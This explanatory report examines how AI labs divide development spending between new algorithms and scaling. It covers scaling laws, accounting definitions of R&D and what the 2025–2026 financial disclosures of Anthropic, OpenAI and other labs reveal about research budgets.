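# How AI labs divide spending between new algorithms and scaling, and how to tell the two apart

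## The question and its background

AI labs, meaning companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the largest AI models, can improve a model in two ways. They can scale a method that already works, giving it more computing power, more data or a larger model. Or they can look for better algorithms, which produce a better model from the same computing power. The labs spend billions of dollars a year on computing and research staff, but they rarely publish how much goes to scaling and how much to new algorithms.

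Hardly anyone doubts that AI labs pay for both new algorithms and scaling. The disagreement is about the proportions, which are hard to judge from outside. An outsider normally sees a finished model, its price and its test scores, and either kind of spending can improve the scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, the hardware, the training compute, the data and the training method, citing competition and safety. In the *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) still describe the lack of public information about how developers build their systems as the main gap in the evidence.

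### From first experiment to customer

The best-documented models come from outside the big companies. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage in the development of a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. The larger model has 32 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. It is small by commercial standards, but it was developed in much the same stages as commercial models.

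Work begins with experiments in which a team trains small models, changes one thing, such as the mix of training text, and compares the results. The comparison is difficult because small models often score no better than chance on the tests that matter, and noise can hide a real improvement. Ettinger and colleagues had to build a set of tests for this purpose, grouping related tasks and dropping some of the noisiest. All of this uses compute, the computing capacity that goes into developing or running a model. People measure compute in money or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers.

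In pretraining, which comes next, the model learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5.5 trillion tokens took about nine and a half days on 512 specialised chips and then 35 days on 1,024. Two short stages followed, one on text rich in mathematics and code and one on long documents. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, count about six FLOP per parameter per token, which puts the main stage at roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. According to Bengio and colleagues, the largest commercial runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times as much.

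Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour and skills. The Olmo team trained the model on examples of good answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass a check. This took about nine days, partly because the team ran each stage several times with different settings.

The final training run, which produces a released model, consists of pretraining and post-training. For Olmo 3, this run lasted about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers applying a recipe the team already had and excludes the cost of research to change that recipe. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) list what else commercial labs spend money on before a final run: trials at various sizes, synthetic data (training text that other models generate)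 and complete models that are never released. They estimate that these cost more than the final runs at the companies they could examine.

Running a trained model is called inference. Labs use inference to answer customers' questions, but also in their own research, to generate synthetic data and for much of reinforcement learning. A lab's spending on inference can therefore include research as well as serving customers.

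### What counts as an algorithm

In AI development, "algorithm" covers nearly every choice that isn't just about quantity. Four kinds come up often.

The architecture is the layout of calculations inside the model. Most language models are transformers, which rely on attention, a mechanism that compares each token with other tokens in the text. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the attention layers in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 with recurrent layers, which carry forward a running summary of fixed size. The hybrid reached the same prediction error on web text with 35% fewer tokens and 35% fewer FLOP. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it matched the original with 49% fewer tokens. The comparison isolates the effect of architecture unusually well for models of this size, though the team also changed a few other settings.

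The optimiser is the rule that turns the model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. AdamW was the default for almost a decade. A newer optimiser, Muon, reshapes each adjustment before applying it. Muon is published and anyone can test it, but estimates of how much it saves vary. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the claimed gain as about a factor of two in compute, and lists the Chinese models GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among its adopters. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reports a much smaller gain, 10–15% fewer tokens for the same error. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 paired comparisons on equal data, but AdamW did better on language when the researchers measured training time, because the standard version of Muon spent over half of that time on its own arithmetic. A faster implementation could reverse that result.

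The training objective is what training scores the model on. In pretraining, the score depends on the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Reinforcement learning can use a different objective, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct.

The data recipe determines which texts a model trains on, how often and in what order. Ettinger and colleagues removed duplicates across trillions of tokens and repeated the better documents more often. The effects of such changes are hard to separate from those of other algorithmic changes, though some people would not call a data recipe an algorithm. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay by a researcher with experience of training models, says better data is much of the reason tiny recent models outperform massive ones from a few years ago. This is a judgement, not a measurement, and the researcher admits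 that a lot of it is "vibes".

### What a scaling law is

Researchers track pretraining with a number called the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Lower is better. A scaling law is a curve, fitted to real training runs, that relates the loss to the resources used. OpenAI used this form for GPT-4:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

Here *C* is training compute, *a* is a positive constant and *b* is a negative one, so the first part shrinks as compute grows. The last part, *c*, is a floor that no amount of compute removes, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which of several good words a writer will pick.

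These curves forecast loss surprisingly well. OpenAI fitted one to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss. An open project called Marin did something similar in 2026 with a forecast it had registered beforehand. The forecast for a run of 10²³ FLOP was within 0.2% of the result and needed 300 times less compute than the run, according to marin-community's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of the project's models. Forecasts like these help explain why a company will risk hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run. However, OpenAI acknowledged that particular skills are harder to predict than loss.

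The curve also shows why scaling gets expensive. The most useful public numbers go back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered part of that data from a published chart and corrected an error in the original fit. Their version has a floor of 1.817 and implies that the distance above it shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.178, if the developer divides compute sensibly between model size and data. The table starts from Chinchilla, the 70-billion-parameter model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their findings, and shows what three equal improvements would cost.

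| Predicted loss | Distance above the floor | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.974 | 0.157 | 5.9 × 10²³ | – |
| 1.934 | 0.117 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| 1.894 | 0.077 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
| 1.854 | 0.037 | 2.0 × 10²⁷ | 63 |

Each row lowers the loss by the same 0.04, but requires a larger multiple of compute than the row before. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 50 times the compute from any starting point. The last row is an illustration, not a forecast, because the floor has a standard error of 0.03 and the fit is based on far smaller models.

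A step of 0.04 is large enough to matter. By the same formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.026 lower than that of Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters, yet Chinchilla scored more than seven percentage points higher on MMLU.

Better algorithms also lower the loss. If the hybrid architecture's 35% saving held at every size, adopting it would be equivalent to having 1.5 times the compute, which on this curve closes about 7% of the remaining gap to the loss floor. A lab could get the same result by renting 50% more chips. Someone who sees only the final loss cannot tell which the lab did, and most outsiders do not see the loss at all.

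### Where the dispute came from

The argument predates the current labs' budgets. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, a program that relied on massive search beat the world champion in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems with built-in knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argued that because computation keeps getting cheaper, hand-built knowledge helps for a while but eventually holds back progress.

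Sutton's argument in the essay leaves an important role for algorithms, though people sometimes misread it to mean that they do not matter. Search and learning, the two methods he recommends, are algorithms, and he advises looking for more methods that keep improving as compute grows.

A year later, Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly as compute rose, over many orders of magnitude, while details such as a model's depth and width made little difference. Doubling the compute cut the loss by about 3.4%. They also advised developers to use most of any extra compute for larger models. With ten times the compute, they recommended training a model 5.5 times as large on 1.8 times as much data.

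Hoffmann and colleagues found that this advice was wrong, and that model size and data should grow at the same rate. Their model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher on a large range of tests with the same compute budget, a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) both support the finding. It works out to about 20 tokens per parameter, though that ratio is best only if training compute is all that counts. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, developers now deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that is cheap to run.

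People who credit scaling and people who credit new algorithms can both cite this episode. The paper is about scaling, but it offered a better training recipe that needed no extra compute, and researchers have since estimated how much compute the recipe saves.

The reply to all this is that scaling alone will stop producing progress. One version of this argument is economic and follows from the table. Bengio and colleagues put the computing cost of a leading training run at about $500 million and of the next generation at $1–10 billion, and they warn that companies may cut back sharply if revenue does not follow. Other versions point to shortages of energy or of good text. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that as models improve, getting better at predicting internet text helps less and less with the things people want, such as solving new mathematics problems. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder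 of OpenAI, has spoken of a new "age of research". In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little agreement among experts, and the plausible paths to 2030 ranged from a plateau to a sharp acceleration.

The phrase "scaling alone" is imprecise, however. According to the same essay, extra compute helps only if the objective, data, architecture, optimiser and infrastructure are right. Earlier optimisers, for example, often failed at large scale. On that account, research made scaling possible, and the remaining question is how much new research each further increase in scale requires.

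### Why the answer matters

Forecasters need to know how AI progress would change if spending on compute stopped growing. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six a year. Together, these gains are equivalent to using 10 to 30 times more compute each year. If spending levelled off, algorithms might keep improving at the same rate. But if labs find new methods mainly by running ever larger experiments, algorithmic progress would slow too, and a forecast that treats it as independent of spending would be far too optimistic.

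Rules that identify powerful models by their training compute have a related weakness. Suppose a rule applies from 10²⁶ FLOP upwards. A developer with a method that saves 35% of compute can build an equally good model with 6.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and stay below the threshold. If efficiency tripled each year, the same model would need only about a ninth of the original compute after two years. Such rules must also specify which compute counts. Denain and Wu point out that people who discuss compute thresholds often mean the final training run, which leaves out the experiments.

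The split also matters for smaller labs. If a leading lab spends mostly on finding out what works, followers can learn the answer cheaply from publications, from rumours or by training on the leader's outputs, which is called distillation. If it spends mostly on scale, they need comparable numbers of chips. Distillation cannot by itself take a lab past the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should devote a larger share of their research compute to final training runs than leaders do, because they can skip much of the search for what works. Of the two followers they had figures for, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, only MiniMax fitted the prediction.

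## How to classify spending as research or scaling

How much of a lab's spending counts as research depends on how research is defined. For example, a lab might train thirty small models to decide how large to make its next big one. This work discovers no new method, but most people would call the small models experiments. Two people who classify such cases differently can report very different research shares for the same budget.

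### Three definitions

The broadest definition counts everything a company books as research and development (R&D), including researchers' pay, experiments and final training runs. The figure is easy to find once a company publishes accounts. But it includes scaling, so a company that only trained ever larger versions of the same model could still report a large R&D budget. The boundary between R&D and ordinary operations can also be vague. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Anthropic's R&D costs include its internal use of its own models, and the company does not disclose how it decides the split of its compute between training, research and serving customers.

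A narrower definition of research counts all development spending except final training runs. Denain and Wu use a version that covers only compute, and they describe the choice as one between exploration and execution. That makes everything before the final run sound like a search for new ideas, when a lot of it may be preparation. The research group Epoch AI, which published their analysis, also leaves "derisking runs", the experimental runs a lab uses to prepare for the final one, out of its estimates of final runs. A derisking run might test a new idea or only check that a settled recipe still works at a larger size.

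The narrowest definition counts only exploratory research, meaning work on methods that the lab does not yet use and that may fail. This is closest to what people usually want to know when they ask how much a lab spends on new algorithms. It is also the hardest to measure, because it depends on why the lab did each piece of work.

### What official definitions of R&D include

Statisticians had to separate research from ordinary business spending long before there were AI labs. For over half a century they have used a handbook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* defines R&D as creative and systematic work that increases the stock of knowledge or finds new applications for it. A project must meet five criteria:

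- Novel: the project aims at findings that are new to the business and not already in use in its industry. Copying and reverse engineering do not count.
- Creative: it starts from original ideas, and goes beyond routine changes to a product.
- Uncertain: nobody can say precisely at the outset what the result will be, or how much time and money it will take.
- Systematic: the organisation plans the work, budgets for it and keeps records.
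- Transferable or reproducible: other researchers could use the result, even if the company keeps it secret. Negative results qualify.

A trial of an untested optimiser easily meets all five criteria. A final training run with a known recipe is harder to classify because it is systematic and somewhat uncertain, but little about it is novel or creative.

The OECD also divides R&D into three types. Basic research seeks new knowledge with no particular application in view. Applied research seeks new knowledge for a specific practical aim. Experimental development uses existing knowledge, and produces more, to make or improve products and processes. In one of the OECD's examples, studying a class of reactions that form polymers is basic research, tuning one of those reactions to make a polymer with useful properties is applied research, and "scaling up" the tuned process from the laboratory is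 experimental development. In an AI lab, the equivalents might be a theory of why large networks learn, a search for an optimiser that saves compute, and the testing needed to make that optimiser a reliable part of the training recipe.

Official R&D statistics can include a good deal of scaling, so a high R&D figure does not imply high spending on new algorithms. The OECD counts work on a prototype as R&D only while the main aim is to improve it further, and it usually excludes trial production runs. AI models don't fit this scheme well, because a lab trains a model once and then copies it, which makes the result of the final run both the last prototype and the first finished product.

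The OECD's rule for very expensive prototypes is more helpful. A shipyard may build the first of a new line of icebreakers almost entirely with existing technology, partly to learn from it and partly to use it. The OECD would count as R&D only the extra cost that arises because the ship is experimental. By that standard, most of the cost of a final training run with a known recipe would not count as R&D.

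American companies follow a different accounting rule, ASC 730. *Definitions of Research and Development*, compiled by the US government statistics centre NCSES, reproduces its text. The rule defines research as a "planned search or critical investigation aimed at discovery of new knowledge", in the hope that the knowledge will help to create a product or process or significantly improve an existing one. Development turns research findings "or other knowledge" into a plan or design for a new or significantly improved product or process. It includes testing alternatives, building prototypes and running pilot plants too small to be commercially viable. Quality control, troubleshooting during production and routine improvements to an existing product normally fall outside R&D.

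Unlike the OECD's definition, ASC 730 doesn't require findings to be new to the industry, so a lab that designs a new model around a rival's published methods can be doing development. The standard also gives companies no reason to publish the split between research and development. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) explains that the same accounting model covers both.

Accounting rules for software make the booked figure even harder to interpret. According to KPMG's *Software data costs* (2026), an AI model that customers can reach only through the company's servers may count as internal-use software. Once such a project has funding and will probably succeed, the company records eligible direct costs as an asset instead of an immediate expense. US rules do not specify where in the income statement the remaining development costs go, and many companies that sell access to their software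 put them under R&D. For software that a company licenses to customers, its accountants must also decide whether retraining a model is an enhancement, which gives it new abilities, or maintenance, which only keeps it up to date. A larger run of an old recipe could easily produce new abilities, so this distinction does not separate research from scaling either.

The US government's survey of business R&D is stricter about software. The version NCSES reproduces does not count new software based on known methods as R&D. A company could therefore count a final training run that uses a familiar recipe as R&D in its accounts but, arguably, leave it out of its survey response.

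### Four questions to ask of a project

Neither the OECD nor the American accounting authorities set out to separate new algorithms from scaling. Their rules do suggest some questions that help:

1. Is the outcome uncertain? Any large run is uncertain in some way, since chips fail and costs overrun, and the OECD accepts uncertainty about time or money. That is too generous for this purpose. The US tax definition in the NCSES compilation is better. Under it, uncertainty exists if what the company already knows does not establish how to make or improve the product, or the right design for it. When the open project Marin forecast the loss of a large run to within 0.2%, there was not much uncertainty of this kind left.

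2. Is the method new to the lab? The OECD also requires it to be new to the industry, which makes sense for national statistics, because copying adds nothing to the stock of knowledge. A lab that has to work out a rival's secret method for itself, however, faces many of the same dead ends as the rival did. If the question is what the lab spends its money on, that work is research.

3. Would the lab spend the money if the recipe were frozen? Imagine that managers ban all changes to the architecture, optimiser, objective and data recipe, but allow more compute, more data and larger models. Final runs would continue, and so would small runs to choose the next model's size. Trials of new architectures would stop.

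4. Does the result carry over to later models? A better optimiser can go into every successor, while the parameters of a particular model lose most of their value when a better model replaces it.

The frozen-recipe question is the most useful because it can divide the cost of a single project, as the OECD's rule divides the cost of an icebreaker. The question about later models is the weakest because work can carry over to them without involving a new method. A cleaned dataset can, and so can a scaling law if the recipe stays roughly the same.

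### Hard cases

Scaling-law experiments can count as either research or scaling. If a lab trains a series of small models to predict how its current recipe will perform with ten times the compute, the cost counts as scaling, because the lab would run the same experiments even if it had stopped changing the recipe. But the scaling-law experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues produced a better training recipe, which was a new method, so they count as research. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, likewise treats scaling-law studies as one of six categories of algorithmic innovation.

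A large run that tests a new architecture is exploratory research, however much it costs, but measuring the research spending is harder if the lab may release the result. Suppose a lab needs a new model anyway and could train one with its old architecture for $400 million. It tries a new architecture instead, which costs $500 million because of extra checks and restarts. If the model is good enough to release, the lab has spent an extra $100 million to try the new architecture. If it fails, the lab still has to spend $400 million on the old architecture, so the full $500 million was extra. If the lab thought the two outcomes equally likely when it started the run, its expected research spending was $300 million. The definition that excludes only final runs seems perverse here, because it counts the same experiment as $0 of research if it succeeds and $500 million if it fails.

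Whether reinforcement learning counts as research or scaling changes over time. A lab's first attempts to train a language model this way on a new kind of task are research, because the outcome is uncertain and the method is new to the lab. Once the method works reliably, running it for longer on more problems of the same kind is scaling. Inventions move from research to scaling as the lab adopts them, so a classification from two years ago may be wrong today even if the work is still called "reinforcement learning."

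The same team often does both research and scaling when it filters data. Inventing a filter and testing it by training small models on filtered and unfiltered text is research, while running the finished filter over trillions of tokens is scaling. The OECD similarly counts data processing as R&D only if it belongs to a project to develop new methods of processing data. With synthetic data, most of the money may go on generating text with a known procedure, even if inventing that procedure took research.

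Faster chip code makes operations cheaper or lets more chips work together, without changing what a model learns from a given number of operations. It therefore counts as algorithmic progress when progress is measured in dollars, but not when it is measured in FLOP. Inventing such code can be research under either measure. The OECD counts work on more efficient algorithms as research if it is based on new techniques, but excludes routine work with known ones. That exclusion would cover most adaptations of existing code to a new chip. The research need not involve much training. Barnett examined 36 innovations used in two families of open models, Llama and DeepSeek, and found that nine took a negligible number of operations to develop. One of the nine was ZeRO, a way to spread the memory needed for training across many chips. Its developers did almost no training, but they had hardware equivalent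 to about 50 Nvidia H100 chips for testing.

Safety research is hard to classify for a different reason. A new technique for detecting deception in a model counts as exploratory research because it is uncertain, is new to the lab, and may carry over to later models. But its purpose is not to get more performance from the same compute, so a lab could spend heavily on such research and make no algorithmic progress, as forecasters use the term. It is best to report this research separately. Standard safety tests before a release are closer to quality control, since a lab would need them even if its recipe never changed.

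### One budget counted three ways

A hypothetical lab spends $10 billion a year on development, not counting the cost of serving customers. A third of its staff budget pays for people who work on new methods.

| Spending ($ billion) | Total | Booked as R&D | All except final runs | Exploratory research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Scaling tests of a chosen recipe | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
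| Synthetic data | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Failed or unreleased models | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Trials of new methods | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Staff | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 9 | 2 |
| Research share | – | 100% | 90% | 20% |

All three percentages are correct. Someone arguing that the lab is devoted to research can cite the 90% of spending that goes to something other than the final product, while someone who thinks AI progress comes mostly from buying chips can reply that only 20% goes to looking for new methods.

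Only $3 billion, or 30% of the budget, is clearly scaling. It covers final runs and scaling tests of the chosen recipe, which the lab would still pay for if it froze that recipe. Another $2 billion, or 20%, is clearly exploratory. The other half of the budget went on synthetic data, failed or unreleased models and the remaining staff, and nobody can classify it without knowing more. For example, the lab may have abandoned a model because a risky idea failed, or because a rival released something better first. The exploratory share would be 35% if half the spending on synthetic data and unreleased models went on testing new methods, and 50% if all of it did.

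Leaving out staff changes the shares again. Of the $7 billion the lab spends on compute, 86% goes to something other than final runs, and 14% goes to trials of new methods. This matters when comparing estimates, because outside estimates often cover only compute.

A more serious weakness of the broader definitions is that they can miss a shift from scaling to new methods, which is the change the argument is about. Suppose the lab moves $1 billion from scaling tests to trials of new methods. This doubles its compute for new methods and raises its exploratory share from 20% to 30%. But the two measures that outsiders have some hope of obtaining don't change. Booked R&D is still 100% of the budget, and spending outside final runs is still 90%.

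### Is the distinction artificial?

Some people would object to separating research from scaling at all. A new method is not much use to a leading lab until someone has shown that it works at scale, and small tests can mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) both found that the benefit of some methods depends on the amount of compute. On this view, scaling tests are the later part of research, and counting only the first small trials leaves that part out. Even a final run is an experiment of sorts, since the lab learns from it how to design the next one.

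The OECD concedes that its types of R&D can rarely be clearly separated within an organisation. American accounting authorities have had a similar problem with software. According to the accounting firm Deloitte, they removed all references to "development stages" from the rules on internal-use software in 2025 because companies do not always develop software in a linear order.

A budget can still be sorted by purpose, because the objection mainly applies to sorting by size or stage. A lab that spends $100 million to find out whether a new optimiser works in a large model is paying for research, while a lab that spends the same amount to choose the size of its next model, with everything else settled, is paying for scaling. The two runs might use the same chips for the same number of days. The OECD also relies on purpose when it counts a pilot plant as R&D until the plant switches to normal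 commercial production, though it admits that the exact cut-off in large engineering projects takes "engineering judgement".

Some research needs little compute. Barnett estimates that about half of the 36 innovations could have been developed with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/25,000 of the compute used in the main pretraining stage of the larger Olmo 3 model. These figures understate the compute required, since they leave out unpublished failed attempts and much of the later work to confirm that a method works in larger models. Still, they suggest that finding a method and confirming it at scale are often separate pieces of work, sometimes done by different organisations, and that a budget can list them separately.

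The objection is right about the $2 billion for scaling tests in the invented budget. Some of that money is research if the "chosen recipe" contains an optimiser that the lab has never used in a large model. Counting all of it as research would double the exploratory share to 40%. Anyone who sorts spending by purpose should therefore expect a range instead of a single number, and the range will be wide unless the lab explains what it was trying to learn from its larger tests.

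A lab is well placed to classify its own spending because its staff know why they started each run. Outsiders usually don't know this, even when they have the lab's own totals. Documents that journalists saw about OpenAI's 2024 spending listed training compute and research compute separately, but Epoch AI had to add the two together because it didn't know how OpenAI distinguished them.

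## What company accounts show

Until 2026, companies whose main business is building AI models had published almost no accounts. In January the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares in Hong Kong, and in October Anthropic published its listing prospectus. OpenAI is still private, but a journalist obtained its audited results for 2025. Readers can estimate from these accounts how much each company spends on developing models and how much on serving customers. The accounts contain far less about how development spending is split between new methods and larger runs of old ones.

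### Where the costs appear

An income statement sorts costs by purpose, so the cost of the same chips can appear on several lines. Anthropic uses one pool of computing capacity for everything. It records chip time as cost of revenue when its model Claude answers paying customers, and as R&D when the chips train a new model or run Claude for its own engineers. Tom's Hardware lists sales and marketing as the company's third main cost. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that this cost was $3.17 billion in the first half of 2026, and that most of it was fees to cloud companies that resell Claude.

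Companies classify pay the same way. A researcher's salary belongs under R&D, a salesperson's under sales and marketing, and a company lawyer's under general and administrative costs. Pay in shares goes in the same category as the employee's salary. The company estimates what the shares are worth when it promises them and records that value as an expense over the years in which the employee earns them. No cash leaves the company, but existing shareholders then own a smaller part of it.

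Anthropic's operating loss becomes a profit when stock pay is excluded. The company had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*, but an "adjusted" operating profit of $1.6 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Stock pay, which OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* puts at $2.2 billion for the same period, explains nearly all of the difference. Anyone who estimates a lab's research budget from adjusted results will therefore miss a good part of what its researchers earn.

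The much larger net loss in NDTV Profit's title has little to do with research. About $72 billion of it was an accounting charge. Most of that charge arose because notes that investors can convert into Anthropic shares rose in value along with the company.

The cost of developing a model goes under R&D even if the model earns money almost at once. OnlyCFO points out that software companies usually build a product once and sell it for years, whereas models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A training run that replaces an ageing model is arguably a cost of staying in business. To show the effect, OnlyCFO moved half of Anthropic's R&D, a share it says is arbitrary, into cost of revenue. The gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after cost of revenue, fell from about 85% to 55.5%.

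### Rented chips and owned chips

The accounts also depend on whether a lab owns its chips, so two labs doing the same research can report different spending. Suppose two labs use identical chips for the same five years. One buys them for $10 billion, and the other rents them for $2.5 billion a year. The buyer reports $10 billion of capital spending in the first year and none after that. Its income statement shows $2 billion a year of depreciation, which is the purchase price spread over the chips' useful life. The renter reports an expense of $2.5 billion every year and no capital spending.

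EBITDA, a popular measure of profit, makes the comparison worse because it leaves out the whole cost of the buyer's chips but includes the whole cost of the renter's. It stands for earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (the equivalent of depreciation for assets such as software).

Anthropic has mostly rented its computing power. Tom's Hardware reports that the company records computing costs "as compute becomes available to us", and OnlyCFO puts its capital spending for the first half of 2026 at $482 million. Its compute bill for the same period was 19 times as large.

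Research computing costs may soon be harder to read from Anthropic's accounts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that leases Anthropic had signed but not yet begun, mostly for computing, grew from about $50 billion in December 2025 to $321 billion in June 2026. Some of these leases are for chips. Under US accounting rules, a lease that gives the user most of the equipment's value is a finance lease. The user records the chips as an asset, spreads their cost over the lease, and reports the interest separately, outside operating costs. If Anthropic's chip leases qualify, part of the cost of its research computing will leave the R&D line even if the research doesn't change.

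### Anthropic's first half of 2026

The primary source is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed with the US securities regulator on 26 October. Tom's Hardware used the filing's figures to estimate how much computing Anthropic used for purposes other than serving customers.

| First half, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute and infrastructure, all uses | 2.33 | 8.95 |
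| Less: cost of revenue | 1.02 | 2.38 |
| Less: free access to Claude, at most | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 1.20 | 5.93 |
| Share of all compute, at least | 51% | 66% |

Subtracting the most that could have been spent on customers gives a minimum for compute spending on everything else. Cost of revenue can include things other than chips, such as customer support, so the compute used to serve paying customers cost at most $2.38 billion, or 27% of the total. Free users also take up chip time, and Tom's Hardware allows up to $640 million for them. Both deductions are as large as they can reasonably be, so at least $5.93 billion was spent on compute for other purposes.

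The true figure is probably somewhat higher. Tom's Hardware does not explain how it arrived at $640 million. Its figure for 2025, $119 million, is almost identical to Anthropic's total spending on sales, marketing and partnerships for that half-year, which suggests that it treated all of that spending as a possible cost of free access. In 2026 that spending was $3.17 billion, but fees to partners had risen by $2.7 billion, which leaves about $500 million for advertising, sales staff and free access together. If free access does belong in this category, the floor is closer to $6.1 billion.

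OnlyCFO's exercise also allows an estimate of total R&D spending. If moving half of R&D into cost of revenue cuts the gross margin by 30 percentage points on revenue of $16.3 billion, then half of R&D is about $4.9 billion and all of it about $9.7 billion, or 57% of Anthropic's operating costs for the period. Compute would make up at least 61% of R&D. If free access cost nothing and cost of revenue was all compute, the share would be about 68%, leaving roughly $3 billion for researchers' salaries, their stock pay and anything else the company books as research.

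Anthropic does not divide the $5.93 billion further, and some of it probably paid for neither training runs nor experiments. According to Financial Express, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026. Using Claude to write code takes computing capacity in place of engineers' time. Some of the code will have been for experiments and some for products, so even a published figure for internal use of Claude would not show how much of that use supported research.

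The rise in the research share from 51% to 66% reflects cheaper serving as well as higher research spending, so it isn't good evidence of a turn towards research. Anthropic spent about five times as much on training, research and internal use as it had a year earlier. Over the same period, revenue grew 14-fold while cost of revenue grew only 2.3-fold. If serving customers had cost as much per dollar of sales as it did in early 2025, the bill would have been more than $14 billion, and the research share would have fallen sharply even with the same research budget.

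Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more computing than it had, so it could have earned money from at least some of the capacity it kept for development. That is decent evidence that managers valued the development work highly, but we can't tell from this whether they valued it for the next large training run or for the methods that might come after.

### The third quarter

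Anthropic added results for July to September in an amended filing on 2 November. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, gives compute and infrastructure costs of $9.86 billion for the quarter, more than for the first half of the year. The nine-month total was $18.81 billion, up from $4.38 billion in the same period a year earlier.

The first-half proportions probably did not hold. Anthropic usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but demand exceeded what it had booked. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* says the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity to make up the difference, which is half of the quarter's bill. If all of that capacity was used to serve customers, serving them took at least 51% of compute spending, compared with at most 27% in the first half. The real share is uncertain because the new chips were pooled with the old ones, and Anthropic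 may have moved research onto them.

Short-term capacity also costs more per chip, so part of the increase bought no extra computing. Measuring research in dollars always carries this problem. If a lab pays 30% more for the same chips, its reported spending on research compute rises 30%, but it can only run as many experiments as before.

The operating loss of $567 million includes a noncash charge of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, the company would have reported an operating profit for the quarter. Both figures are of little use for judging how its research budget changed.

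### OpenAI's audited results for 2025

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but its audited statement for 2025 became public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the *Financial Times* verified it. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, therefore treats the numbers as reported rather than filed. They are still better evidence than most leaks, because the statement had been audited and covered a completed year. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion.

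R&D, the largest part of those costs, rose from $7.81 billion in 2024 to $19.18 billion in 2025, when it was 56% of all costs and well above revenue. OpenAI paid $10.59 billion of the 2025 amount to Microsoft.

Microsoft is OpenAI's largest supplier of computing, so the payment gives a rough idea of how much R&D spending went to compute. If everything OpenAI bought from Microsoft for R&D was computing, and it bought none elsewhere, compute made up 55% of R&D spending. But "largest supplier" implies that there were others. About 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue went to Microsoft. If Microsoft's share of the computing for R&D was the same, OpenAI's total spending on that computing would be $13.1 billion, or 68% of R&D spending.

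Either figure could be wrong. The accounts show who was paid, and a payment to Microsoft can cover software and support as well as chips. The 81% is also only a rough guide, because cost of revenue can include charges unrelated to computing, and a company may use one supplier for serving customers and another for training. If Microsoft provided only half of the research computing, the total computing bill would exceed the whole R&D line, which is impossible because that line also includes researchers' pay. A share between 55% and 75% seems likely, though the lower end assumes that nearly all the Microsoft payments were for computing.

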